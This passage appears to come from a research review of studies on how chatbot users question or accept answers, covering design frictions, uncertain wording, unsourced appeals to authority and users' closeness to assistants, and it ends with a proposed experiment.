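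Slowing people down has drawbacks even when it works. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One required users to draft their own reply first, another answered only with questions, and a third showed its text only while the user held down four keys. All six made the work slower and more demanding, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, and some of the added effort, such as holding down four keys, doesn't involve checking a claim.

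### What people question in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined ordinary chatbot use rather than experiments, where people know they are being studied. They used 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. An AI model sorted users' next messages by whether they accepted an answer, asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed it. Of the 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim, 28.7% contained a request for support or a challenge.

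Uncertain wording made little difference to how users responded. When an answer contained uncertain wording, the odds that the user would ask for support instead of accepting the answer were 10% higher, and the odds of a challenge were 4% higher. By comparison, the odds of a challenge roughly doubled when the chatbot refused all or part of a request. In conversations about technical help, users made slightly more requests for support and fewer challenges when the wording was uncertain, so some may have treated the uncertainty as an invitation to ask.

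Expressions of uncertainty may still influence people, despite these figures. Someone who read "I'm not sure" and then searched the web would be counted as accepting the answer if her next message moved on to something else. Chatbots may also hedge more on some kinds of question than others. The researchers detected uncertainty by searching for set phrases, which appeared in 62% of Grok's replies, too often to help a user much in deciding which replies to doubt.

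Chatbots also often appealed to authority without giving a source. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% included a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the matches in a small check were correct. The second may be too low, because the collections may not have kept every source. Even so, the answers appealed to authority far more often than they included a link.

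The user and the task seemed to matter more than the wording. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. But most of that link disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, so some conversations contain much more questioning than others. This fits the browser logs in *The Decision to Verify*, where checking looked largely like a personal habit. However, Biswas and Lin's study can't separate the effect of the person from that of the task, and it doesn't show whether the users who objected were right.

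### Users who feel close to the assistant

None of the studies here tested these remedies on people who already felt close to an assistant. Participants in the medical experiment spent only about 20 minutes with theirs. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forcing prompts against manipulative tactics in longer chatbot conversations.

The nearest evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which some participants watched a short video about AI companions before using the fictional assistant Theta. When Theta contradicted itself, people were less confident in their answers, but the number they got right did not detectably change. But watching a video about AI companions is very different from having a companion.

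Closeness could change the effect of an assistant's doubt in either direction. A user who feels an assistant cares about her might take "I'm not sure" seriously, as she would from a friend. Or she might admire its honesty and trust its other answers more. One participant in the medical experiment thought the assistant expressed doubt "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". On average, though, first-person doubt didn't make the assistant seem more human.

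Expressions of doubt made people less willing to use the assistant, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot for longer therefore has a reason to leave out such doubt, even if it helps people judge the answers.

Researchers could extend the month-long trial of friendly and distant chatbots to test whether closeness changes how people respond to a chatbot's doubt. In the last week, both groups would answer questions with known answers, and the chatbot would either express no doubt, express it at random, or express it when its confidence was low. Researchers would count the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they rejected to see whether well-placed doubt works as well on users of the friendly chatbot as on users of the distant one.
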